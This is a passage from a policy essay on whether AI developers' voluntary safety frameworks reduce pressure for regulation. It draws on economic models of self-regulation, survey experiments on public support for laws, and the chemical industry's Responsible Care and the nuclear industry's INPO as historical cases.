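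When a law is unlikely, a small amount of voluntary restraint is enough to keep people from campaigning for it. When a law is certain, the firm would have to restrain itself anyway and can save a little by acting first. When the likelihood is in between, the public would accept only a large amount of voluntary restraint, but the firm still has a good chance of escaping the law, so it risks the law instead.

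Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action may therefore come in two waves as a law becomes more likely, with a quiet period between them. This could explain why companies restrain themselves when no law seems close. Lyon and Maxwell give the example of American companies that were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Similarly, a company that publishes a safety framework before any bill exists may still have regulation in mind.

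Firms may also be unsure how much it would cost their opponents to organise. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, where the mandate would be 0.5, greater uncertainty about this cost raised the best voluntary cut from 0.32 to 0.37 when organising was fairly expensive, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.39 when organising was cheap.

### Boycotts, delay and the danger of doing too well

Activists can put pressure on a firm without going through a legislature, for example by organising a boycott. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how boycotts, self-regulation and public regulation interact over time. They find that when there is no active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. Firms that face an active regulator restrain themselves to head off public regulation, and the possibility of private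 pressure then helps firms and hurts activists.

Egorov and Harstad also find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Maxwell and colleagues' model can't capture delay, because consumers choose only once whether to organise. If AI models are becoming more dangerous each year, a late rule may be much worse than an early one with the same text. Egorov and Harstad say their theory is consistent with there being more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. This is weak support, since the two places differ in many other ways.

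In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, Baron (2014) models a firm facing a legislature that deadlocks easily. The firm restrains itself just enough that lawmakers can't agree on anything stricter. Activists can push the firm further by making the issue matter more to voters in the districts of lawmakers with deciding votes. Lobbying then becomes more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and restrains itself more.

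Voluntary restraint can also lead to stricter rules. In Denicolo (2008), firms that go beyond what the law requires give lawmakers a signal to tighten it, since lawmakers may, for instance, conclude that strict rules are affordable. Suppose the firm in the illustration shows that restraint costs less than anyone thought, and a campaign could now win a mandate of 9 instead of 8. The firm would then have to offer 6 instead of 5. A firm that fears strict rules therefore has a reason to hide how easily it could comply. An AI developer in this position might keep quiet about a cheap safeguard, or describe a reliable test as experimental.

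A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may want to send the signal. Denicolo notes that DuPont and the oil company Arco did more than the law required and also called for stricter regulation. Maxwell and colleagues rule out this motive by assuming that all firms are identical, so no firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs.

### Free-riding

When several firms would benefit from avoiding a law, each would like the others to pay for the effort. Delmas and Keller (2005) define free-riding as benefiting from another firm's actions without sharing the costs, and warn that it can destroy a voluntary programme's credibility. They studied WasteWise, a US government programme in which companies volunteered to reduce their solid waste.

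In Maxwell and colleagues' model, free-riding makes it harder, but not impossible, to head off a law. If all the firms but one make the cut they would have chosen together and the last firm refuses, consumers organise, but they win a milder law because the other firms have already cut pollution. The last firm benefits from the milder law without having paid for those cuts, so it prefers to refuse. When the cuts are smaller, a firm will do its share if the share is cheap and refusing would bring on the law. Firms that can't coordinate therefore head off regulation in fewer cases than those that can, and only when organising is relatively expensive for the public.

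In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson also find that some firms take part even though others free-ride. In their model, the government threatens to tax a whole industry unless it meets an emissions target. A group of firms has reason to cut emissions while the rest do nothing. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, even though it doesn't meet the target at the lowest possible cost.

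AI developers without a framework would benefit in the same way if the twelve companies with one helped to delay a law. How much these holdouts matter depends on the public's reaction, and survey experiments suggest that near-universal participation matters.

### Which assumptions fit AI poorly

The public in the illustration knows that each unit of restraint is worth 10. Nobody knows the equivalent value for AI safeguards, since experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are and which measures would prevent them. If people believed that each unit was worth only 3, a mandate of 8 would be worth 24 to them, less than the 30 it costs to organise. They would not organise, and the firm could avoid a mandate without offering any restraint, even if the true value was much higher. People might learn the true value only after a disaster.

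Companies can also raise the public's estimate of what restraint is worth. Safety frameworks describe how AI might help someone build a biological weapon, which may alarm readers. If people came to believe that each unit of restraint was worth 20, the firm would have to offer 6.5 units to keep them from pushing for a law. A company interested only in avoiding a law would therefore have reason to play down these dangers, so frank warnings in a framework are some evidence against that motive. A company might still issue them for other reasons, such as impressing investors with the power of its models.

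Maxwell and colleagues also assume that consumers can see total pollution but not each firm's share, and that no new firms enter the market. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and the public knows many of them by name. A small number of firms should find it easier to coordinate and harder to free-ride unnoticed. But these companies differ in their costs, their customers and what they want from the law. New developers can also enter the market, and they may ignore the existing developers' promises.

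The government in the model has no opinions of its own and only responds to pressure from both sides. Real governments may oppose regulation for their own reasons, such as a wish to stay ahead of other countries. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) shows that government-backed voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Such a programme would then result from the law's failure rather than cause it.

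Government opposition also reduces the restraint a company has to offer. In the illustration, if a national law overrode state laws and limited any mandate to 3, the public would have nothing to gain from organising at a cost of 30. A firm that cared only about heading off regulation would then offer no restraint. A firm that still restrained itself would need another reason, such as its own safety concerns, customer pressure or the expectation that a later government would be less friendly.

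## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens demand for laws

The economic model assumes that people have less reason to campaign for a law once firms restrain themselves. Survey experiments can test this assumption. Researchers describe a voluntary effort to some people and not to others, or question the same people before and after, and compare their support for a law. In the best-known experiments, on environmental issues, voluntary programmes reduced support for strict laws. In later experiments, support rose slightly or hardly changed.

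### Modest programmes and strict laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. To reach activists, they worked with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, which emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts in late 2013. Of these, 2,374 people completed the survey. The researchers also sought activists by emailing 10,710 people who had signed an online climate change petition they co-sponsored, and 1,722 clicked through.

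Respondents read short arguments for and against a strict law, then said whether the government should adopt it. They answered again supposing that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a milder step, and once more supposing that only half had. Malhotra and colleagues wrote a modest and a demanding version of the voluntary step for each of six issues.

| Issue | Proposed law | Modest programme | Demanding programme |
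|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Car fuel efficiency | Require 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban it | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides, which can harm bees | Ban them | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
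| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban them | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban them where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the modest programmes barely went beyond existing rules. American standards already required new vehicles to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, although the voluntary minimum of 40 would have applied to every car. Insecticide labels already had to explain how to avoid harming bees, so training farmers added little. The tuna programme was more ambitious, since only 2–3% of the world's oceans were protected from tuna fishing.

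Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict laws. Malhotra (2019) illustrated the effect with simulations. Without self-regulation, the side that favoured a law dominated in 68% of cases. The figure fell to 4% when all companies joined a demanding programme, and to 16% when they joined a modest one. Companies could therefore get about four-fifths of the political benefit from the cheaper programme. These percentages don't show how many respondents changed their minds, because a small shift in opinion can decide many contests when the two sides are evenly matched.

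### Why participation matters

In a 2017 draft of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that voluntary programmes reduced support for laws only when nearly all companies in the industry joined. The published version reports only that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The experiments compared full participation with half, so they can't show whether 80% or 90% would be enough.

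People have good reason to care how many companies take part. If half the tuna companies stay out of protected waters, the other half can still fish there, whereas a law would bind them all. Malhotra suggests people may see self-regulation as a true substitute for a law only when the whole industry takes part.

A company that wants to head off regulation therefore gains little by acting alone and has a reason to recruit its rivals. On this evidence, Anthropic's policy would have done little to weaken demand for a law in September 2023, when no other developer had such a policy. The joint promises at the Seoul summit came closer to the full participation that weakened demand in the experiments, but several developers still had no full framework in July 2026. People may still count this as full participation if they take "the industry" to mean the best-known American developers rather than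 everyone who could build a dangerous model.

### Experiments in which support rose or barely moved

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested two opposing hypotheses about what happens when a company changes its practices. People may conclude that the private sector is dealing with the problem and no law is necessary, or the change may draw their attention to a problem that needs a law. One question behind the research was whether McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens affects its customers' support for banning the cages (American Bar Foundation, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*).

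Dana and Nadler found in two studies that corporate announcements can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depends on people's politics. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) describe the increase as moderate but stronger among conservatives. Conservatives who distrust regulators may be more willing to believe a business that treats a rule as workable. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

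Kim and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance, on more than 2,800 Americans in total. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. Some also read that the company supported or opposed a bill to introduce deposits on bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for such bills. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but did not help it persuade people to support or oppose the bill.

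In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoid insecticides, an issue on which many people have no fixed view and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Participants read real publicity about Walmart's efforts, with backing from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation still rose, by about 3 points out of 100.

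Two reactions to reading about Walmart's efforts may have nearly cancelled out. People who read about them thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation. But they also thought the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support. Kim and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so their evidence for the two reactions is weaker than their evidence for the overall effect.

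They also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of industry-wide action, again asking the same people before and after. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had understood the scenario, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, which was borderline statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

The share of companies taking part explains some of the disagreement. Support for laws rose when people read about a single company and fell most when they imagined a whole industry acting. But Kim and colleagues' repeat test involved a whole industry and found almost no effect, so full participation does not guarantee a large one.

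How far the law goes beyond the voluntary step probably also matters. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what a company had already chosen to do, and the company's example suggested that its competitors could comply. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about bans. Someone who thinks recycled packaging deals with the problem can easily decide that a ban on plastic goes too far. This explanation is also incomplete, because one of the three laws in the Walmart experiment was a full ban on neonicotinoids, and combined support for the three laws still rose.

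The type of issue explains less of the disagreement, since two of the conflicting results are about the same insecticides. Opinions on familiar issues may still be harder to change, which would fit the lack of any effect for Coca-Cola.

Another possibility is that respondents guessed what the researchers were looking for. Malhotra and colleagues asked the same people about the same law several times and reminded them that companies were acting "without being required by the government". But Kim and colleagues' repeat test also questioned the same people twice and found a much smaller effect. Kim and colleagues preregistered their plans and used real corporate publicity, so their results are the better guide to how the general public reacts to an actual pledge. They did not repeat the tests on activists and officials.

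No experiment has used real pledges while varying participation and the strictness of the law separately. On current evidence, voluntary action most likely has small effects on public opinion, which can either increase or decrease demand for laws.

### When critics call the effort greenwashing

Critics of AI companies often try to expose safety washing, in the hope that people will then demand laws. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested a similar strategy on 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age. He wrote demand for further regulation as

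R = R(P(L), M(L))

where L is how much people think firms already do, P is the benefit they expect from more government policy, and M is the cost they expect firms to bear if they do more. As L rises, P falls and M rises, so people want less regulation. An accusation of greenwashing should lower L and so increase demand for a law.

Kolcava assigned people at random to read about plastic packaging or about emissions from imported cars. Some read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure, some about the industry's voluntary measures, and some about the measures followed by an accusation of greenwashing. One such measure was retailers' promise to use at least 12,000 tonnes less plastic packaging by the end of 2020, equal to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste.

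The accusation made people see the measures as less effective and made them less likely to believe that protecting the environment also served firms' profits, but it changed their support for new laws only modestly. People on the political right, whose earlier views clashed most with the accusation, were more likely to respond by supporting regulation. Kolcava concludes that organised petitions and campaigns are more likely to hold firms to account than broad shifts in opinion. If the same is true of AI, a report that companies have weakened their frameworks may damage their reputations without much increasing demand for a law.

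### What carries over to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments change support for AI laws. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature mattered.

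Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than the reverse. Their preference for government over technology firms as the regulator was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government, those in Brazil slightly preferred the firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The small overall gap suggests that some people might accept self-regulation if they thought it would make AI safe. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that companies had already acted, so they did not test whether a pledge reduces demand for a law. People express a much stronger preference when asked directly. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by an advocacy group called the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred required review of AI to voluntary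 review by 65% to 22%.

Frameworks may affect opinion more by reducing worry about AI than by building trust in companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. In the survey analysis *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the apparent effect of trust in companies depended on whether the analysis controlled for perceived risk. The same analysis suggests that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for regulation. These are correlations, and people who already dislike regulation may simply be more inclined to trust AI.

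Public doubt about AI companies should also limit any effect of voluntary action on demand for laws. Malhotra and colleagues told respondents to assume that companies kept their promises, but AI developers have to persuade people of this. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 9% of American adults thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly benefit the companies.

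Frameworks might still increase support for laws like SB 53 while weakening support for stricter ones, if both Dana and Nadler's results and those of Malhotra and colleagues carry over. A law requiring developers to publish and follow a framework resembles Dana and Nadler's laws, since it would require what leading companies already do. Requiring a licence for every advanced model, or banning the training of one, is closer to the strict laws in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. The record of American state bills that CSIS describes fits this pattern, but lobbying or lawmakers' caution could also have produced it.

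Any effect on the public also requires people to have heard of the frameworks. In experiments, researchers show participants a pledge, but many voters may never read about a company's capability thresholds. Legislators and their staff are much more likely to know about the frameworks. Malhotra and colleagues' finding on officials may therefore matter more for AI than their finding on voters, but Kim and colleagues and Kolcava tested only the public.

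### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would use real framework text where possible and vary the following separately:

- Participation: respondents read that one leading developer, half of them or all of them have a framework. A comparison group reads a neutral text instead.
- Strength: the framework promises only to test models and publish the results, or also to stop developing a model that crosses a threshold.
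- The law: every respondent rates, in random order, a law that makes the framework compulsory and a law that requires government approval before a model's release.
- Later news: after answering, half of those who read about a framework learn that the companies have weakened it, and they then rate both laws again.

The first two features produce six groups, and the comparison group makes seven. In the Walmart experiment, 3 points out of 100 equalled about one seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 770 people in each group, or roughly 5,400 in all. For a 2-point effect, they would need about 12,000 in all. If a small experiment found no effect, that would therefore be only weak evidence that there is none.

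The researchers should also ask respondents to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a representative, because the economic model concerns campaigning and people can hold an opinion without acting on it. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any change lasts. The study must also include a separate sample of legislators and their staff, even if it can detect only large effects.

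If an industry-wide framework reduced support for government approval but not for a law codifying the framework, critics would have direct evidence that voluntary action can shift demand towards milder rules. If the weaker framework reduced demand for a law as much as the stronger one, companies that only wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to promise more. If neither the public nor officials responded to any version, critics would have to look for the influence they suspect in lobbying and other private contact with lawmakers.

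## Two earlier industries: chemicals after Bhopal and nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Survey experiments can show how people react to a voluntary promise, but not whether firms keep it or what lawmakers do in the following years. The American chemical and nuclear power industries provide some evidence on both. Each had an accident that turned the public against the whole industry, and each responded with a national programme of self-regulation. The chemical programme, Responsible Care, had no working penalties in its first years, and its members cut toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies. The nuclear programme had inspections, financial penalties and the backing of a regulator. Nuclear plants became more reliable, although it is hard to show how much of the improvement the programme caused.

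### How Responsible Care began

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 2,000 people and injured an estimated 200,000, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*, an investigation of the chemical industry. Eight months later, a leak of the same gas from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent 134 people to hospital.

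Responsible Care began slightly before the Bhopal disaster. Canada's chemical producers published their first statement of commitment in February 1984, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. They later made the programme compulsory for members of their association, and in 1988 they presented it to the American Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). The CMA made it a condition of membership in October 1988, according to Quality Digest, or in 1989, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

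By then the American industry had lost the public's trust. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. People who lived away from the factories did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone. Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where citizens and government thought the industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

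The CMA said it wanted to improve its members' performance and thereby their public image. Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the argument that the industry acted "to head off an avalanche of regulation". This is plausible, since chemical manufacturers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and at the end of 1985 legislators in 35 states were considering 100 bills on the public's right to know about toxic chemicals. But Basta attributes the argument only to "some", and fear of the laws that followed Bhopal can't explain a Canadian statement written ten months before the disaster.

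### What members promised

CMA members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and how suppliers and customers handled chemicals. They specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

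Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The first AI safety frameworks likewise left each developer to judge its own compliance.

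In *Addressing Skepticism about Responsible Care* (2001), based on remarks to a CMA meeting in 1990, the consultant Sandman thought the industry had made extraordinary progress, though mostly reluctantly and under pressure. He called the programme "much more successful as performance than as rhetoric". King and Lenox tested the claim about performance.

### Members against non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal emissions register that Maxwell and colleagues also used. Of the firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox compared them with all the other chemical firms.

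Chemicals differ greatly in how harmful they are, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for instance, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each factory by the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A firm's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by each factory's share of the firm's production. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

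Firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. They were also dirtier than other firms of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms may join because membership makes them look like everyone else and offers some protection after an accident. But members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier in comparison.

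After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the ordinary comparison. King and Lenox also compared each firm and factory with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between them:

| Estimated effect of membership on yearly improvement | Compared with non-members | Compared with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (significant) | −0.070 (not significant) |
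| Factories | −0.021 (significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

The estimate of −0.045 is about a ninth of a standard deviation, so the yearly difference was small. The comparisons over time are less precise because they rely only on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

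The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In the firm-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could have contributed to this by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. Lenox gave simpler reasons in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), mainly crediting public pressure and more efficient production.

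The study's models explained less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions often fall suddenly when a factory installs new equipment. King and Lenox also did not test whether members had fewer accidents, although an accident had destroyed the industry's reputation.

### The move to outside certification

By 1998 industry leaders were publicly admitting that Responsible Care had disappointed them, and the programme was moving towards third-party checks. Replying to the research in 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the programme's reform. If the report is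 right, outside researchers using data from a disclosure law helped to correct a weakness that peer pressure among members had not fixed.

King and Lenox's data end before these changes, so their results don't show whether certification reduced emissions. The US national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill viewed the programme more favourably. It cited an analysis describing how executives of leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. That account describes how members tried to influence one another, but it is weaker evidence about results than comparing members' emissions with those of non-members.

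### Did Responsible Care head off regulation?

Right-to-know laws, which require companies to disclose toxic chemicals, are a good test because the industry fought them both before and after it adopted Responsible Care. In 1986, California's voters passed Proposition 65, which made companies warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Congress created the Toxic Release Inventory the same year. Both laws came after Bhopal but before the CMA adopted Responsible Care, so the American programme could not have prevented them.

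PBS reports that no citizens' right-to-know initiative passed in the years after 1986. This may not have been due to Responsible Care alone, because the CMA was also spending heavily to defeat such measures. It estimated that fighting state initiatives could cost $25 million to $70 million, and it drew on a special fund five times between 1989 and 1994. The targets included a Massachusetts proposal to reduce the use of toxic chemicals, a broad environmental initiative in California and a right-to-know initiative in Ohio. One of Responsible Care's ten principles committed members to work with government and others on "creating responsible laws, regulations and standards".

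The industry lost at the federal level. In 1995 it persuaded the House of Representatives to pass a bill that would have made it almost impossible to add 286 chemicals to the inventory, which had started with about 300, but a Senate filibuster stopped the effort. The CMA then sued to remove the new chemicals, and an appeals court unanimously rejected its case in 1997.

The record on disclosure therefore doesn't show that Responsible Care headed off any law. At most, the programme may have helped to defeat some state initiatives, and the industry's campaign money explains those defeats at least as well. In Maxwell and colleagues' economic model, firms restrain themselves to avoid paying for a political fight. The chemical industry paid for both Responsible Care and the fight, which suggests that it didn't expect the programme to satisfy the public.

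Disclosure may also have done more than Responsible Care to reduce pollution. A Dow Chemical executive quoted by PBS said that "mandatory disclosure has done more than all other legislation put together" to make companies cut emissions voluntarily. This is one man's opinion, but it fits King and Lenox's results, because members and non-members both had to report.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

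In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the government to prescribe strict standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, two months after the commission's report, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

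*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed history of INPO, presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Rees writes that utilities had operated in isolation before the accident. Afterwards they saw badly run plants as a threat to them all, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, adds a financial reason, arguing that federal nuclear liability law had made the operators insurers of one another.

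The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described an inspection as it worked in about 2010:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks analysing data from the plant. About a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third are staff from other utilities who join for that inspection only.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, where it also watches operators deal with simulated emergencies.
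3. It writes a report and gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year, INPO's president shows all the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade in a private meeting. The head of a company with a 4 has to explain it on the spot.

Plants with good grades also pay lower premiums to the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sees the grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, which no utility had ever tried to do.

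INPO now alternates full reviews with smaller visits and monitors plants' data continuously, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If a utility ignores its findings, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive and then its board, and can finally suspend its membership. If a utility breaks federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

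INPO did not have this authority from the start. In a presentation on its history, Wallace says some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives then reviewed it and made it stronger. The decisive case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. It sent more inspectors and more letters but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had helped to remove them, but its own pressure had not been enough to fix the plant.

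### Did INPO make reactors safer?

By 2010 American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year than in the 1980s. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical plant was producing more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says INPO made these high levels of safety possible and calls its inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

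This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Many of the performance figures come from INPO, which keeps individual plants' grades secret. INPO says plant staff would be less frank with inspectors if the grades were public. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit for the improvement to the utilities' own teams.

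The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead traces nuclear safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and to tougher regulation after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

The lack of another serious accident is also hard to interpret. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a critic who said the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. At those odds, even if safety had stayed the same, there would have been about an even chance of no severe accident in that time.

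INPO did not prevent regulation from tightening after Three Mile Island, but it may have made later regulation lighter. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC treats training programmes accredited by an INPO-linked board as meeting its own training rule. In 2026 Nieh defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The White House had told the NRC to shift resources from oversight to licensing, so INPO's record was not the only reason for the plan.

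### Why the results differed

Both industries had reason to fear regulation, and a wish to avoid it therefore can't explain why one programme seems to have worked better. The design of the programmes and the circumstances of the industries differed in several ways:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, but never used | Higher premiums, pressure on executives and boards, suspension |
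| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | INPO staff and employees of other utilities visit plants |
| Exposure to another firm's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, plus shared insurance |
| Existing regulator | None that enforced the codes | The NRC, which inspects plants itself and can close them |
| Lobbying | The same association ran the programme and fought new laws | INPO does not lobby |

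King and Lenox believe that sanctions mattered most and that "informed outsiders" have to impose them. A trade association has neither the legal power nor much incentive to punish its own members, and it can protect them by changing how the public sees a problem instead of fixing it. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because a utility that defied INPO knew the NRC might step in next. Ellis, a former head of INPO, included accountability and independence among his five reasons for its success but not the NRC's power, though Peach Bottom supports Rees's view.

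After Bhopal, chemical companies knew that one firm's accident could harm them all, but this shared risk does not seem to be enough by itself to make self-regulation work. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the industry as a whole, so each firm is tempted to free-ride. In nuclear power, NEIL's premiums counter that temptation by making a badly run plant more expensive for its own operator.

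Evidence from the oil spill commission suggests that it matters who runs the programme. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and also lobbied against regulation, the same two roles the CMA had in the chemical industry. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

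Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, and the industries also differed in other ways. INPO had only 26 member utilities in 2010, and regulation had limited competition between them, which made cooperation easier. Wolak and Taylor warn that later changes in the electricity industry have increased the conflict between public safety and companies' finances. Nuclear safety also pays for itself more obviously than cutting pollution does, since, according to Place, recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

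Electric utilities did not regulate themselves as well on coal ash. When political opposition blocked rules on the toxic ash, utilities relied on a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash and water. Utilities had accepted strict inspection of their reactors, where the NRC backed INPO, but no regulator backed the coal ash plan in the same way.

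AI developers are few enough to organise something like INPO, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them. But when they wrote the first safety frameworks, they had no equivalent of NEIL or the NRC, and they competed much harder than the utilities did in 1979.

INPO may have less authority over new reactor companies than over its original members. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to start up advanced reactors quickly was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee small reactors. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. Newcomers may still have to meet INPO's standards, because insurers consult those standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and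 how much to charge.

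## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far companies kept them

AI companies made their first joint safety promises at the White House in July 2023. Unlike the nuclear operators that accepted INPO's inspections, they had no accident to respond to and no regulator backing the promises. There were eight promises, and nobody could directly enforce them. By the end of 2024, the average signatory had published evidence of keeping about half of what it had promised. Congress still has not passed a law requiring the same things, but that does not show that the promises prevented one.

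### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to make a model do harm. The tests had to cover weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.
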